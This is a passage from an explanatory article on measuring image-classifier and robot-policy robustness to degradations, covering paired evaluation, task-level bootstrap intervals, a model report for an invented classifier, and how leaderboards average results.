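In a paired evaluation, the evaluator keeps each image's result under every condition, not only the totals. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort these results into five groups. The model can stay right, go from right to wrong, go from wrong to right, repeat the same wrong answer, or swap one wrong answer for another.

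Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. An image that is hard when clean is usually hard when degraded, so part of the random error cancels. Across the 44 classifiers, pairing cut the variance of the measured drop under artificial degradations to about a third, as tripling the number of photographs would.

The same method works across types. The invented classifier's mean drop on its five unseen types is 21 points, give or take 15. Its mean gain over the baseline on those types is 1 point, give or take 3.4. The second margin is smaller because a type that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Five types are therefore too few to estimate how much the classifier will lose on an unseen degradation, but nearly enough to conclude that noise training makes little difference to that loss.

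Wei and colleagues then used pairing to compare artificial changes with real ones. They had 1,000 ImageNet photographs that earlier researchers had shown on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many combinations of lighting and camera settings. Recapturing photographs this way is slow, so Wei and colleagues asked which ones a team should recapture first to find as many failures as possible if it has time to recapture only 20% of them.

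They ranked only photographs that a classifier got right when clean, using its confidence in the correct label. They measured this confidence on the clean photograph, on 18 artificially degraded copies, and on 18 copies with "natural" changes (flips, small shifts, zooms, rotations and slight brightness changes). The table gives the share of failures among the 20% ranked as most at risk, averaged over the milder recapture conditions.

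| Basis of the ranking | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 20% |
| Clean photograph | 58% | 36% |
| 18 "natural" changes | 60% | 37% |
| 18 artificial degradations | 67% | 45% |

Artificial degradations predicted real failures better than gentle everyday changes did, and the everyday changes were hardly better than the clean photograph alone. Wei and colleagues warn that the two sets differ in strength as well as in kind, so the artificial set may have predicted failures better simply because it was harsher. Under the most extreme recapture conditions, where classifiers failed on more than 90% of the photographs, no ranking did noticeably better than chance.

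The result covers which photographs fail, not which types of degradation cause failures. A team can use it to choose photographs for an expensive test of real motion blur, but not to replace that test.

### Counting variants of one task

Evaluators often make many test items from a few originals. In *HOG-WAM*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare a new program for controlling a robot arm with an old one. During training, the new program also learns to predict the edges and outlines in future camera images. They tested both programs on 10,030 variants of 40 basic tasks, with changes in seven categories, including lighting, camera position and sensor noise. The new program succeeded on 75.26% of the variants and the old one on 74.49%, a gain of 0.78 percentage points before rounding.

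If the 10,030 results for each program were independent, the margin for this gain would be about 1.2 points. They aren't independent, because a program that can't pick up a bowl will probably fail in most variants of that task. Dong and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks:

1. The tasks come in four groups of ten. From each group, draw ten tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every variant of each drawn task, with the results of both programs.
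3. Calculate the difference in success rate.
4. Repeat 20,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The interval for the overall gain runs from −1.14 to 2.67 points, so its margin is about 1.9 points instead of 1.2. Sensor noise is the only one of the seven categories whose interval excludes zero, with a gain of 4.75 points (0.88 to 8.74). The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of categories. Even if the new program made no difference in any category and the categories were independent, at least one interval would have about a 30% chance of excluding zero.

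The interval for sensor noise accounts for the choice of tasks, which is what Dong and colleagues wanted to check, but not for the choice of degradation types. If we treat the seven types as the sample, the mean gain is 0.5 points with a margin of 2.7. Evaluators should resample tasks or degradation types depending on which they want to generalise to.

### A model report

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found 18 studies that used degraded images in training. In ten of them, the degradations in the test appeared to match those in training, though the reviewers could not confirm this. The reviewers consider such a match an unfair test of rare events.

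For the invented classifier, the report in the table below would settle such questions. The "avoidable" part of a drop is the part that a reference model recovered.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | Clean photographs, and copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Training range | Gaussian noise from 0.05 to 0.20, no other type |
| Pretraining | None, so there is no undisclosed data |
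| Tuning | On clean photographs only |
| Test images | 50,000 new photographs, the same ones in every test |
| Clean score | 90% (baseline 91%) |
| Drop at trained levels | 4 points at σ = 0.10, 9 at σ = 0.20 |
| Drop at a held-out interior level | 6 points at σ = 0.15 (baseline 41) |
| Drop beyond the range | 28 points at σ = 0.30 (baseline 71), of which 8 were avoidable |
| New combinations of trained types | None possible, because training used only one type |
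| Mean drop on five unseen types | 21 points, 95% interval 6 to 36 |
| Mean gain over the baseline on those types | 1 point, 95% interval −2 to 4 |
| Worst unseen type | Motion blur, 35 points, of which 25 were avoidable |
| Choice of unseen types | The team chose them before testing, for being unlike noise, and not at random |
| Not tested | Reference models for the other four unseen types, and noise combined with an unseen type |

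If the team had started from a model trained on undisclosed web data, it would have to write "unknown" in the pretraining row. It could then no longer call motion blur, fog or pixelation unseen, and the rows for unseen types would need the heading "types absent from fine-tuning".

From the same results, a team could write, "Our classifier is robust to unseen image degradation, losing only 6 points under conditions not used in training." The 6-point loss is correct, but it was measured at σ = 0.15, inside the training range.

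The table supports this claim instead: "Training on Gaussian noise cut the accuracy loss from 41 points to 6 at a held-out noise level inside the training range. On five types of degradation absent from training, it changed accuracy by about 1 point on average, and the classifier still lost 35 points on motion blur." A buyer whose camera shakes would then know to expect a large loss from motion blur.

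### Does this cost too much?

The team can test more types without classifying more images. Suppose it can run 250,000 classifications. If it tests five types on 50,000 photographs each, the margin for the mean drop is 15 points. If it instead tests 50 types on 5,000 photographs each, the score on each type is uncertain by about 1.4 points, but the margin for the mean falls to about 3.5 points.

Testing fewer levels of each degradation can also reduce the number of tests. Wei and colleagues used 18 artificial degradations, made up of nine types at two levels each. The nine stronger versions alone revealed 67% of the failures on screen and 46% in print, almost exactly the same as all 18. A team that wants to know the level at which its model starts to fail still needs several levels of the types that matter most, but it could first test a long list of types at one fairly strong level.

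Most of the effort goes into creating the degradation types and training the extra models. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new types to end up with ten, and a leave-one-out design with 31 types takes 31 rounds of training. A small team can reuse published types after checking them against its training data. It should train the baseline first, because every test can use the same one, and train reference models only for types that cause large drops in performance and that users are likely to encounter. If it can test only two or three unseen types, it can still report them by name and make no claim about the rest.

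### Does a ranking need a single average?

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages its results over the 19 types of CIFAR-10-C at each level, which it describes as standard practice, to separate the effect of stronger degradation from the peculiarities of single types. Averaging is sensible for a graph of accuracy against level, but an average alone hides those peculiarities, which are the main source of uncertainty in a claim about unseen types.

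A leaderboard needs a number to sort by, and the mean score on unseen types is a reasonable one, but the order can depend on a few types. In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues tested their two robot programs under four degradations of the camera image. The new program's average success rate was 1.56 points higher. Its gain was 4 points under mixed noise and less than 1 point under each of the other three, so mixed noise accounted for nearly two thirds of the average gain.

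A leaderboard can allow for this by comparing models type by type. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix has an error of 52.4% and AutoAugment 55.7%, a gap much larger than the variation between training runs, which is at most about 0.3 points for either model. But AugMix beats AutoAugment on only seven of the ten types, and the 95% interval for its mean advantage, with types as the sample, runs from about −1 to 8 points. A careful leaderboard would put AugMix first on these ten types and mark the two as tied for unseen degradation in general.

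It could also let users sort by a single type. For pictures with a checkerboard pattern over them, for example, AutoAugment is the better choice, with an error of 43.8% against 46.1% for AugMix.
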